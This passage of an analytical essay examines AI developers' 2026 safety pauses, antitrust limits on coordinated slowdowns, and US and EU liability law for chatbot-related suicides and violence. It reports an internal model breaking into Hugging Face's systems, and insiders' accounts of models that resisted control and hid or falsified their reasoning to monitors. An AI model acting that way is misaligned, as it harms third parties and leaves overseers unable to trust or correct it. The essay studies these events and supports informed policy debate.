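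The clause may not last in this form. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August the company was rewriting it, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). On 1 September OpenAI announced that its Astra model was the first to reach the framework's "Critical" level for cyberattacks. At that time, the company's *Path to Astra* still directed readers to the April 2025 announcement that contains the clause.

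### Pauses that companies did take

The breach in Constantin's title happened in July 2026, when an internal OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI said in EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) that it then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. It also restricted the models' internet access and extended its monitoring to most uses of its models, inside and outside the company. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both the breach and early evidence of Astra's hacking ability as signs of growing risk.

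Constantin estimates that the new monitoring requires about 20% more compute. Unlike a pause, this overhead continues for as long as the monitoring does. OpenAI accepted it after an embarrassing accident at another company, which fits the view that developers spend on safety once the harm starts to have consequences for them.

Anthropic's delay in November had no such trigger, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei. On 30 November 2026, eleven days after the company's shares began trading, Amodei (2026) announced several measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for a model that does not yet exist. The delay was at least six weeks, from November to January. Separately, the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, which screen for dangerous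 requests. It had also restricted its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring.

Anthropic postponed the training run to improve the security of the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy it, and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it follows human intentions. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The company could extend the delay if it is unhappy with its progress by January. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

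Anthropic's pause on releases holds back products that customers could be paying for now. Delaying the training run does not affect sales until the model would have been ready, and the reassigned staff are no longer making models more capable. In a passage quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), Amodei describes the delays to release and internal use as costly but gives no figure. Anthropic could afford them, having just raised $81 billion in its share offering.

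The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the forty-two-day training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this figure is slightly too low, but the delay would still gain everyone else very little time. The main reason is presumably that research continues during the delay, so the postponed run can start with better methods and make up most of the lost time.

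Lifland's group was more impressed by Anthropic's plan to wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using each new frontier model to help develop the next, although this measure sounds smaller. If the company kept this up throughout AI's takeover of AI research, the group expects it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants legislation to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days, which the group estimates would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five. All these estimates are very uncertain. They also cover only the timing of dangerous capabilities, and six weeks of work on security could make the next model safer even if it arrived on almost the same date.

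After Anthropic announced the training delay, its shares rose by about 7% when the market opened and closed 15.9% up, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). This counts against the view that shareholders always want the faster option, but it is weak evidence that they valued the delay. Nolan reports that there had been rumours over the weekend that Anthropic had found ways to defeat encryption with AI, so investors may have bought shares because they thought the company had a remarkable unreleased model.

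Amodei also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, but says that it does not always do so and that circumstances occasionally force its decision. The November delays are better evidence than Amodei's general claim because they have dates, and outsiders can check whether the company keeps to them.

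### What employees told Axios

Six days before Amodei's essay, Axios published a less reassuring account of both companies, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), based on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. The sources said many employees no longer believed that the strongest internal models could be released safely. In internal tests, those models had been difficult or impossible to control, and some had hidden their reasoning or given false explanations of it to satisfy human monitors. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

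Far more money is at stake here than in a six-week delay. A developer that never released its best models would give up the sales meant to pay for them and still owe payments on its compute contracts. Several employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profit over safety.

OpenAI replied by pointing to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and mentioned the pretraining delay that Amodei would announce the following week.

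Some people Mills spoke to favoured keeping the strongest models for internal use only. This would protect the public from misuse by customers, but commercial pressure would remain, because a model that speeds up a developer's own research is valuable even if nobody else can buy it. It would also hide the model from customers and injured users who might otherwise hold the developer to account. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

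Two dozen unnamed sources cannot establish what most employees at two large companies think, and people who are alarmed are more likely to talk to a reporter. But insiders, unlike outsiders, have seen how the unreleased models behave in tests. Their account also fits the companies' recent decisions to restrict internal use and add monitoring.

### Why companies do not simply agree to slow down

A developer that slows down alone loses business to its rivals, as in the two-developer example. Amodei and other executives say it also loses influence. In his essay, Amodei argues that Anthropic can start a "race to the top," in which job candidates and customers choose it for its safety practices and competitors then copy those practices. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that a company in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

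Anthropic's argument about falling behind holds only if the rivals that would gain are less careful than Anthropic. Every developer that considers itself the most responsible will reach the same conclusion, and they cannot all be right. Lifland also disputes the reasoning. His group would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and would resume only if attempts to negotiate an international slowdown failed. Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

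In a July 2026 open letter, employees of leading AI developers called for developers to have the ability to slow down together. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's response that AI might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it.

In the United States, an agreement between competing AI developers to slow down could be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and private claimants who win can recover three times their losses. Safety is a poor defence under this statute, because competitors cannot justify a restraint by arguing that competition is itself harmful. The Supreme Court rejected such an argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), where engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by claiming that low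 bids would lead to dangerous buildings. Developers who agreed to delay releasing models would have to distinguish their case from the engineers', perhaps by presenting the agreement as a common safety standard that improves the product.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. They allege that the companies' leaders entered into an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that to survive a motion to dismiss, a complaint needs facts suggesting an actual agreement, not just parallel behaviour by competitors. Several executives saying similar things in public may not meet that standard. But private meetings about release dates would give plaintiffs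 much stronger evidence, so even a weak lawsuit gives lawyers a reason to keep their clients out of such meetings.

According to the Associated Press, Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could hold safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. They may have had different activities in mind. Sharing a method for testing models carries fairly low legal risk, because each company still decides when to release its models. Agreeing on a common timetable for training or release is much closer to what antitrust law prohibits.

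The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, reported in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would help companies predict what the government will challenge, but it would not bind private claimants, so the subscribers could have sued anyway.

Legislation avoids most of this problem. If a statute requires every developer to wait, the companies do not need to agree with each other. Courts have also long protected competitors who jointly lobby for a law. Amodei now asks for rules that would let the government block the training or release of models whose safeguards have not kept up with their capabilities. Johnson reports that Amodei would let a federal centre decide when a pause is warranted.

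### How outside experts grade developers

Companies are hard to compare from single episodes because each faced different decisions. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, tries to compare them systematically in its *AI Safety Index*. For the December 2025 edition, its staff collected evidence on 35 indicators from public documents and a questionnaire sent to the companies. The indicators covered six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Eight independent experts then graded eight companies in each area.

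Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ overall, and Google DeepMind received a C. The other five companies, including Meta and xAI, scored in the D range. No company scored above a D for existential safety, which concerns plans for controlling AI that exceeds human abilities.

The companies' ranking is more informative than their letter grades. The institute has long argued for slowing AI development, so its strict standard is unsurprising, but it applied that standard to all eight companies. A larger weakness is that the experts mostly graded what companies disclose. A developer may score badly if it has good practices but doesn't publish them, or score well for information sharing if it publishes a frank report about dangerous models. The grades also predate Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause, the Hugging Face breach and the delays of November 2026.

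### Which decisions become public

Relying on disclosed information distorts the record of individual decisions even more, because a company can publicise its restraint whenever it likes, while a lapse usually surfaces only if somebody is hurt or an insider talks. The account of GPT-4o's testing came from employees who talked to reporters and later from bereaved families, and the doubts about unreleased models came from unnamed staff. Anthropic and OpenAI announced their pauses themselves.

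Companies sometimes disclose unflattering decisions. OpenAI explained its mistake over sycophancy, although only after users had made the problem obvious, and Anthropic published its rewritten policy. Some restraint must also go unreported, since a developer may not want competitors to know that it has postponed a model. The public record is most likely to omit cases in which managers shortened a test, released the model and had no accident. If such cases are common, the record makes developers look more careful than they are, and an accident that follows a shortened test will look like an isolated mistake.

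Outside evaluators with access to a company's internal information can find some of these cases. Anthropic has given evaluators from several organisations access similar to that of its employees. One evaluator, the non-profit METR, reviewed internal data and interviewed staff, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Evaluators with such access could also record how often the company shortened or postponed a test.

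## How an injured user can hold a developer liable

Most injury lawsuits against AI developers concern people who confided in a chatbot and later killed themselves, lost touch with reality or attacked someone else. The largest group of cases is in San Francisco, where the Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) placed twelve cases against OpenAI under one judge in February 2026 as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding 5431. The group had grown to 33 by 1 December, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). State attorneys general have also filed suits, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

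| Case | Main allegation | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, federal court, Florida | A companion chatbot contributed to a 14-year-old's suicide | Settled in January 2026 |
| Coordinated ChatGPT cases, including *Raine v. OpenAI*, state court, San Francisco | ChatGPT encouraged suicide or delusions | 33 cases in December 2026; the parties dispute whether ChatGPT is a product |
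| *Lyons v. OpenAI*, federal court, San Francisco | ChatGPT fed the delusions of a man who killed his mother and himself | A judge let the case continue in April 2026 |
| Florida State University shooting, federal court, Florida | ChatGPT encouraged the gunman | OpenAI asked for dismissal in September 2026 |
| Tumbler Ridge school shooting, federal court, San Francisco | OpenAI put its image ahead of public safety | OpenAI asked for dismissal in September 2026; in December a judge ordered the release of the shooter's conversations |

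None of these cases has reached a jury. The February order also paused further challenges to the complaints until a new judge took over. This delayed *Raine*, even though the Raines had opposed the grouping. Early in 2026, Mondaq's *How generative AI cos can navigate product liability claims* noted that the court in *Raine* had not resolved duty, defect or causation.

### Whether the developer owed a duty

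The general duty of care is harder to apply in these cases because the immediate harm came from the user. American courts distinguish between defendants who made a danger worse and those who failed to protect somebody from it. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), the California Supreme Court confirmed that a defendant generally has no duty to protect people from a third party without a special relationship, such as that between a school and its pupils.

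A developer's best defence is that it did nothing to create the danger. In the Florida State University case, OpenAI told the court that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The woman suing OpenAI alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the shooting, which, if proved, would mean the company contributed to the danger.

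In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. But in *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), it declined to impose a duty to prevent suicide on a church's pastoral counsellors, partly because the duty might discourage people from offering counselling. A chatbot seems closer to the pastors because it has no professional licence. However, unlike the pastors, a developer sells subscriptions and can monitor millions of conversations for signs of danger.

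OpenAI has a weaker claim to ignorance about the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, because it had banned the shooter's account the previous June and decided not to alert the police. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that people present at the shooting filed thirty complaints in September. OpenAI responded with dozens of motions to dismiss, according to *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026).

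Knowing that an account is alarming is not the same as foreseeing a particular attack. A duty based only on actual knowledge would also reward developers for not looking for warning signs. A court could reduce that problem by asking what a reasonable developer would have looked for, whether or not the defendant looked.

### Whether a chatbot is a product

Strict product liability applies only to products. Developers can cite *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), in which two mushroom collectors trusted an encyclopedia, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. But it contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools, and suggested that software might sometimes be a product too.

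In *Garcia*, the judge applied a similar distinction to a chatbot. Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer, had spent months talking to characters on the Character.AI app before he died. In May 2025 the judge refused to dismiss her product claims. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (2025) explains that the judge treated the app as a product so long as the alleged defect lay in its design and not in the ideas its characters expressed. The alleged defects included characters with human mannerisms, no age check, and no way to report a problem or exclude indecent content. The judge reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of these defects. The judge also let claims proceed against Google as an alleged supplier of components.

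This reasoning could apply very broadly, because everything a chatbot writes depends on some design choice. Lawyers disagree about what the judge decided. Winston & Strawn read the ruling as finding that the app is a product, while Mondaq describes that question as still open. The judge ruled before hearing any evidence, and other courts don't have to follow the ruling.

Earlier decisions about social media are split. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) contrasts a California ruling that Facebook is "more akin to a service" with a federal ruling that examined each feature separately. It also notes that OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" in its filings, although the coordinated proceeding is named the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases.

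Lawyers have started to prefer the feature-by-feature approach. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) notes that it lets claimants proceed without a general ruling on whether software is a product. Even a developer that wins may first have to disclose its internal tests. Congress could settle the legal question by passing the AI LEAD Act, a bill that would apply product liability law to AI systems (Bloomberg Government, *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*).

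The approach works better for some injuries than for others. A missing age check is plainly a feature. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that in October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued over a schedule that ChatGPT allegedly gave her for reducing her anti-seizure medication. In that case the danger is in the advice itself, as it was in the mushroom book. The customer in the bathroom case would face the same objection, and would do better to base the claim on the weakness in long conversations than on the sentence that recommended mixing two cleaners.

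### What makes a design defective

In California, a claimant can prove a design defect under either of two tests, which the state's Supreme Court set out in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978).

The consumer-expectations test asks whether the product performed as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect when used in a foreseeable way. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that the Raines rely on this test. It appeals to families because jurors can apply it from their own experience, and few parents expect a homework helper to discuss suicide methods with a child. But in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court limited the test to products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience. A developer will argue that people have no settled expectations about how a language model should behave after 300 messages in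 one day.

Under the risk-utility test, the court weighs the danger of a design against its benefits. It considers how serious and likely the harm is, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what users would have lost with it. In California, once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the developer has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. In many other states the claimant has to identify a reasonable alternative design, which is much harder for someone without access to the company's engineers.

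A language model makes that task harder still, because no programmer wrote the harmful sentence and there is no line of code to correct. National Law Review quotes Dario Amodei admitting that developers do not know precisely why a model produces one word rather than another. This gives developers only a limited defence, because a claimant can propose a change around the model, such as a filter, an age check or a rule that ends certain conversations, and can compare the product with an earlier version or a competitor's. Character.AI has since banned users under 18 from open-ended chat, so the company would struggle to argue that such a restriction was impossible. In federal court, however, a claimant normally cannot use a later improvement to prove that the earlier design was defective, only to show that the change was feasible if the company disputes that.

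To win a claim for failure to warn in California, an injured user has to show that the developer knew or could have known of the risk, that users would not have recognised it, and that the lack of a proper warning contributed to the injury. The developer will point to its on-screen notices, which can help its defence. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia judge rejected a radio host's defamation claim over a false ChatGPT answer, partly because OpenAI had repeatedly warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong.

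A notice about mistakes is of little use to a parent if the danger is emotional dependence. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, and a claimant injured earlier will ask when the company first knew. The answer may differ from victim to victim. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that the judge in *Lyons* said the risk that Stein-Erik Soelberg would harm himself may not be the same as the risk that he would attack his mother. Partly for that reason, the judge let the federal case brought by Soelberg's estate proceed alongside the state case brought by his mother's estate. The judge did not rule on whether OpenAI was liable for either death.

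### When a safeguard is worth its cost

Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test for negligence in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a runaway barge. A defendant is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the cost (or burden) of a precaution, P is the probability of an accident without it, and L is the size of the loss. When the precaution would reduce the risk without removing it, the right-hand side is the harm it would prevent.

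Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million and would prevent five injuries, each valued at $10 million. The safeguard would prevent $50 million of harm, more than it costs, so the developer has a duty to its users to include it and is negligent if it doesn't.

Now suppose that only one victim in ten recovers anything. Some never learn that the product was at fault, and others cannot prove it or cannot find a lawyer. Leaving out the $20 million safeguard then costs the developer an average of $5 million in damages, so it saves $15 million by breaking the law. Complying is in the developer's financial interest only if more than 40% of victims recover in full, because 40% of $50 million is $20 million.

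Economists' standard remedy is to multiply the damages. If only one victim in ten recovers, that victim should receive ten times the loss, here $100 million, so that the developer pays for all the harm it does. Punitive damages can have this effect, but California requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, so ordinary carelessness is not enough. The US Supreme Court also indicated in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. A $100 million award would fall just below that threshold, with $10 million in compensation and $90 million in punitive damages.

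Judges usually tell juries that the defendant should have acted as a reasonably careful company would, without showing them this arithmetic. A company that did the calculation openly may be punished for it. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California appeals court upheld punitive damages over the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, citing evidence that managers knew of the danger and had weighed the cost of fixing it against the injuries. The case gives developers another reason to write less down, even though Hand's test depends on such comparisons.

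### Suicide and crime as intervening causes

A developer is liable for a defective or careless design only if the design caused the injury. In its November 2025 answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI said that their son Adam had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had misused the service.

The Raines answer by comparing Adam's use of ChatGPT over time. In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, they allege that OpenAI loosened its instructions on self-harm twice, in May 2024 and February 2025. Adam's use allegedly rose from a few dozen conversations a day in January 2025 to more than 300 by April, with ten times as many messages containing self-harm language. The timing suggests that the February change contributed to the increase, but a teenager whose condition was worsening for other reasons might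 also have used ChatGPT more.

General statistics cannot settle such a case either. OpenAI disclosed in October 2025 that about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users discussed suicide, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. Some people in a group that large would have died whatever the chatbot wrote, and it may have kept others alive. Families do have an unusually good source of evidence, because the company usually has a record of every exchange. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that the public will be able to read one of these records. The record will show what ChatGPT wrote, but a jury would still have to judge what the shooter would have done without the chatbot.

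Even if the chatbot contributed, a developer can argue that a suicide or deliberate crime breaks the link between any earlier carelessness and the harm. Courts traditionally accepted this argument, but they usually make an exception when the act was foreseeable, especially if the risk of that act is what made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, a pharmacy that sells poison to a customer who has just announced a plan to use it would struggle to avoid liability by blaming the customer.

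California courts have applied these ideas to media companies with opposite results. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a radio station offered a prize to the first listener to reach a travelling disc jockey, and two teenagers racing to get there forced another driver off the road. The California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station because the station could have foreseen reckless driving. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), an appeals court threw out a claim that an Ozzy Osbourne record had led a young man to kill himself. The court found that Osbourne had no relationship with him and no reason to foresee his death.

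A chatbot replies to one person who may just have described a plan, so the cases with explicit warnings look more like the radio contest case. Other claims are closer to the record case. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son died in Lebanon in April 2026, said the chatbot had made his son believe that a person of his character was going to suffer. The family would have trouble basing liability on a philosophical idea alone. Focal News reports that their lawsuit also alleges that the boy asked ChatGPT whether he should kill himself and that it romanticised death, which is a stronger basis for their claim.

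### Defences based on speech

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) protects online services from liability as publishers of information that somebody else provided. It has defeated many claims against social media companies, but it is a weaker defence for chatbot developers because a chatbot composes its own sentences. A developer can reply that the model only condenses what people have already written, much as a search engine does. *Intellectual Property Litigation, Protection, and AI Legal Matters*, a law firm's commentary, identifies whether a chatbot authors or synthesises its output as the unresolved issue. The statute counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information as its provider, so the search-engine comparison is hard to sustain when a chatbot writes a reply to one distressed user. The defence would be stronger if the chatbot had only quoted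 a web page.

Section 230 might not block a claim about design, even where other people wrote the content. In 2023 the judge in the federal social media litigation rejected the companies' argument that the statute and the First Amendment disposed of the whole complaint, and assessed the features one by one (*ECF 430 Order granting and denying in part*). She allowed claims about weak parental controls and age checks to continue, but found that Section 230 protected several choices about how to display other users' posts.

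The First Amendment is probably the more serious defence for a chatbot developer. *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (George Mason University, 2026) outlines Character Technologies' motion to dismiss, which made this argument first. The judge in *Garcia* accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech. But she was not ready to hold that the output was speech, because the defendants had not explained "why words strung together by [a Large Language Model] are speech".

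The company asked for permission to appeal immediately, and the free-speech organisation FIRE supported the request. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) points out that civil damages can threaten speech just as regulation can. The judge denied the request in July 2025, and the case settled before a higher court could review her ruling.

That ruling may not last. People read a chatbot's answers for information and opinion, and if those answers had no First Amendment protection, a government could ban chatbots from criticising it. But protection would not necessarily defeat the families' claims. The court in *Weirum* rejected the radio station's First Amendment defence even though its broadcasts were undoubtedly speech. Courts could protect what a chatbot says about politics or philosophy and still allow damages when it gives a particular person practical help with suicide.

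### What the terms of service can exclude

Developers also try to limit claims by contract. OpenAI's 2025 terms for American consumers sent most disputes to private arbitration, ruled out class actions, and capped the company's liability at the greater of $100 or what the user had paid in the previous twelve months. An arbitrator's decision is usually private and sets no precedent, so other victims would learn very little from even a successful claim.

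These terms protect a developer much better against small financial claims than against claims for death or serious injury. California does not let a company contract out of liability for fraud, deliberate injury or gross negligence, and a disclaimer does not protect it from strict liability when a defective product injures someone. Minors can usually cancel their contracts. Relatives who bring their own wrongful-death claim are generally not bound by an arbitration clause that only the deceased accepted, with an exception for medical malpractice. The terms also do not bind bystanders, such as most of the victims at Tumbler Ridge.

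Suing is harder for an adult user who survives, because a court may send the claim to arbitration before it considers whether the chatbot was defective. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that a California judge refused in September 2026 to force ChatGPT users into arbitration with Microsoft. That dispute concerned competition law and a different company, so the ruling is of little help in predicting how a court would treat an injury claim against OpenAI.

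### Damages and confidential settlements

A family that proves its case can recover its own losses from the death, and the estate can pursue claims the victim could have brought. The Raines also want a court order requiring OpenAI to add safeguards for minors and other vulnerable users. Such an order could protect more people than a payment would, but the family would have to refuse any settlement that omits it.

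Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle *Garcia* in January 2026, together with lawsuits from families in Colorado, New York and Texas. The terms are confidential, so outsiders do not know how much the companies paid or whether they promised to change anything. The public will probably never see the internal documents that a trial would have brought out. Character.AI had restricted teenagers' use of open-ended chat before the settlement, and the lawsuits may well have prompted that change.

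Nobody can judge how strongly lawsuits deter a developer without knowing the settlement amounts. If the families received $1 million each, settling was cheaper than almost any safeguard, whereas $100 million each would give other developers good reason to redesign their products, provided they found out. The law firms behind *Garcia* also represent many of the families suing OpenAI, so they can use what they learned in the next negotiation even if regulators and parents never hear of it.

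Settling gets a bereaved family money sooner and spares them a trial in which the defence would examine the child's mental health and home life. But later claimants then have to argue the same legal points from the beginning.

### What the Meta and YouTube verdict suggests

The jury verdict closest to an AI case concerns social media. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said their platforms had addicted her as a child and damaged her mental health. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and another $3 million in punitive damages.

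The verdict shows that plaintiffs can win on negligence even after a court rejects their product liability claims. In *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court rejected the strict product liability claims but let the negligence claims proceed, and the jury later found the companies negligent. If the San Francisco judge accepts that ChatGPT is a service, the families suing OpenAI could still pursue negligence claims. The Los Angeles jurors were also willing to blame a platform's design for a psychological injury that had several possible causes.

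The chatbot cases differ in ways that help each side. Meta and YouTube mostly displayed other people's posts, so the claimant had to separate the harm done by their design from that done by the content. The families suing OpenAI can quote text the product itself generated. But the claimant against Meta and YouTube, a young woman, was alive to testify about years of use, and her lawyers had internal research on how the platforms affected teenagers. Many of the chatbot claims concern a death after a few weeks or months of use, and a jury may hesitate to hold a company responsible for a suicide or a murder even if it would do so for anxiety and depression.

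The $6 million verdict is a tiny deterrent, since OpenAI earned that much about every eighty minutes in the third quarter of 2026. But the verdict matters because thousands of similar claims are waiting, and a first award gives both sides a basis for estimating what the rest are worth.

### Whether broad liability would deter useful products

John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, opposes strict liability for AI because he argues that courts see the harm a system does but miss most of the good. In a passage that JURIST quotes, he warns that strict liability could discourage systems that are "on net, vastly beneficial".

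Suppose a chatbot that discusses suicidal feelings prevents thirty deaths a year and contributes to ten, while one that refuses to discuss them does neither. The first saves twenty more lives overall, but its developer could face ten lawsuits, and none of the thirty survivors will pay it for saving them. Under strict liability, the safest business decision is to refuse, which is worse for users.

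In the early 1980s, lawsuits over childhood vaccines similarly drove several manufacturers out of the American market, although the vaccines prevented far more illness than they caused. Congress responded in 1986 by creating a fund, financed by a tax on each dose, that compensates injured children without requiring proof of fault.

The argument is weaker against the claims that families are making. They mostly object to particular features, such as flattery, persistent memory and replies that keep a conversation going, and a developer might be able to change these and still save the thirty lives. The developer can also present evidence of benefits under the risk-utility test, but has much less room to do so under the consumer-expectations test. Vaccine makers had clinical trials to prove what their products achieved. A developer that wants credit for preventing deaths should have to produce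 evidence of comparable quality, and this requirement would at least give it a reason to collect that evidence.

### A duty of loyalty to users

Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog proposed in 2021 that companies entrusted with people's personal data should owe them a duty of loyalty, which would forbid designs that conflict with those people's best interests. The idea extends easily to companies that earn more when people talk to their chatbots longer. Lawyers and doctors owe such duties because their clients and patients depend on them and cannot easily check their advice, and a lonely teenager depends on a chatbot in a similar way.

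A duty of loyalty would change what a claimant has to prove. The Raines allege that five days before the GPT-4o launch, OpenAI replaced an outright refusal to discuss self-harm with an instruction never to "change or quit the conversation", because refusals reduced engagement. Negligence law requires them to show that this change was unreasonable and caused Adam's death. If OpenAI owed Adam a duty of loyalty, the central issue would be whether it had put its revenue ahead of his interests. A court can also order a disloyal adviser to hand over its profits, which would remove the financial incentive for disloyalty even where the injury is hard to value.

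Lina Khan and David Pozen set out the main objections in 2019, when they criticised an earlier proposal to treat online platforms as fiduciaries. Directors already owe loyalty to their company and its shareholders, and a business that depends on engagement cannot easily serve both shareholders and users. Khan and Pozen also doubted that such a general duty would change the business model much. A developer could argue, with some justification, that judges are badly placed to decide how long a lonely adult should spend talking to a machine.

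A duty of loyalty to the user would not protect bystanders, and it may conflict with their safety. It could favor keeping a user's secrets, which is what the Tumbler Ridge families complain OpenAI did. Any such duty would need an exception for threats to others, like the one in *Tarasoff*. A narrower rule seems more workable. It would forbid developers to train or reward a model for prolonging conversations with people who show signs of crisis. This would cover the most troubling allegations in *Raine* without requiring a court to define every user's best interests.

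### The European Union's new rules

The European Union has passed legislation answering several questions that American judges are still considering. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes the developer strictly liable for defects. It covers medically recognised psychological harm as well as physical injury, and no contract can exclude or limit the liability. The directive does not apply to free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

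A claimant still has to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link, but the directive makes this easier in stages:

- A claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets.
- If the developer fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
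- If the product was defective and the injury is typical of that defect, the court presumes that one caused the other.
- If proof remains excessively difficult because of technical complexity, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

The developer can rebut each presumption. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence. The defence could matter a great deal for language models, because their makers often say they cannot predict what a model will do. But it depends on what was discoverable, regardless of what the developer knew, so skipping an available test would not help a developer.

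The directive also weakens the argument about intervening causes, because a developer's liability is not reduced when a third party, such as a gunman, contributes to the harm. The victim's own fault can still reduce it, so a developer could argue for reduced liability in a suicide case.

European law also distinguishes products from ideas. The directive's preamble states that information is not a product. In *Krone* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice had already held that a newspaper was not liable under the old directive for a health tip that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. If a chatbot recommends a toxic mixture of cleaners, its developer will compare itself to the newspaper, and the customer will reply that defective software produced the tip. European courts will have to choose between these arguments. For some time, they will also have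 to decide which directive applies, because the old 1985 directive still governs products placed on the market before the deadline. A developer that updates its model every few weeks may dispute which version caused the injury and whether an update changed the model enough to make it a new product.

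## How liability is divided among developers, businesses, investors and users

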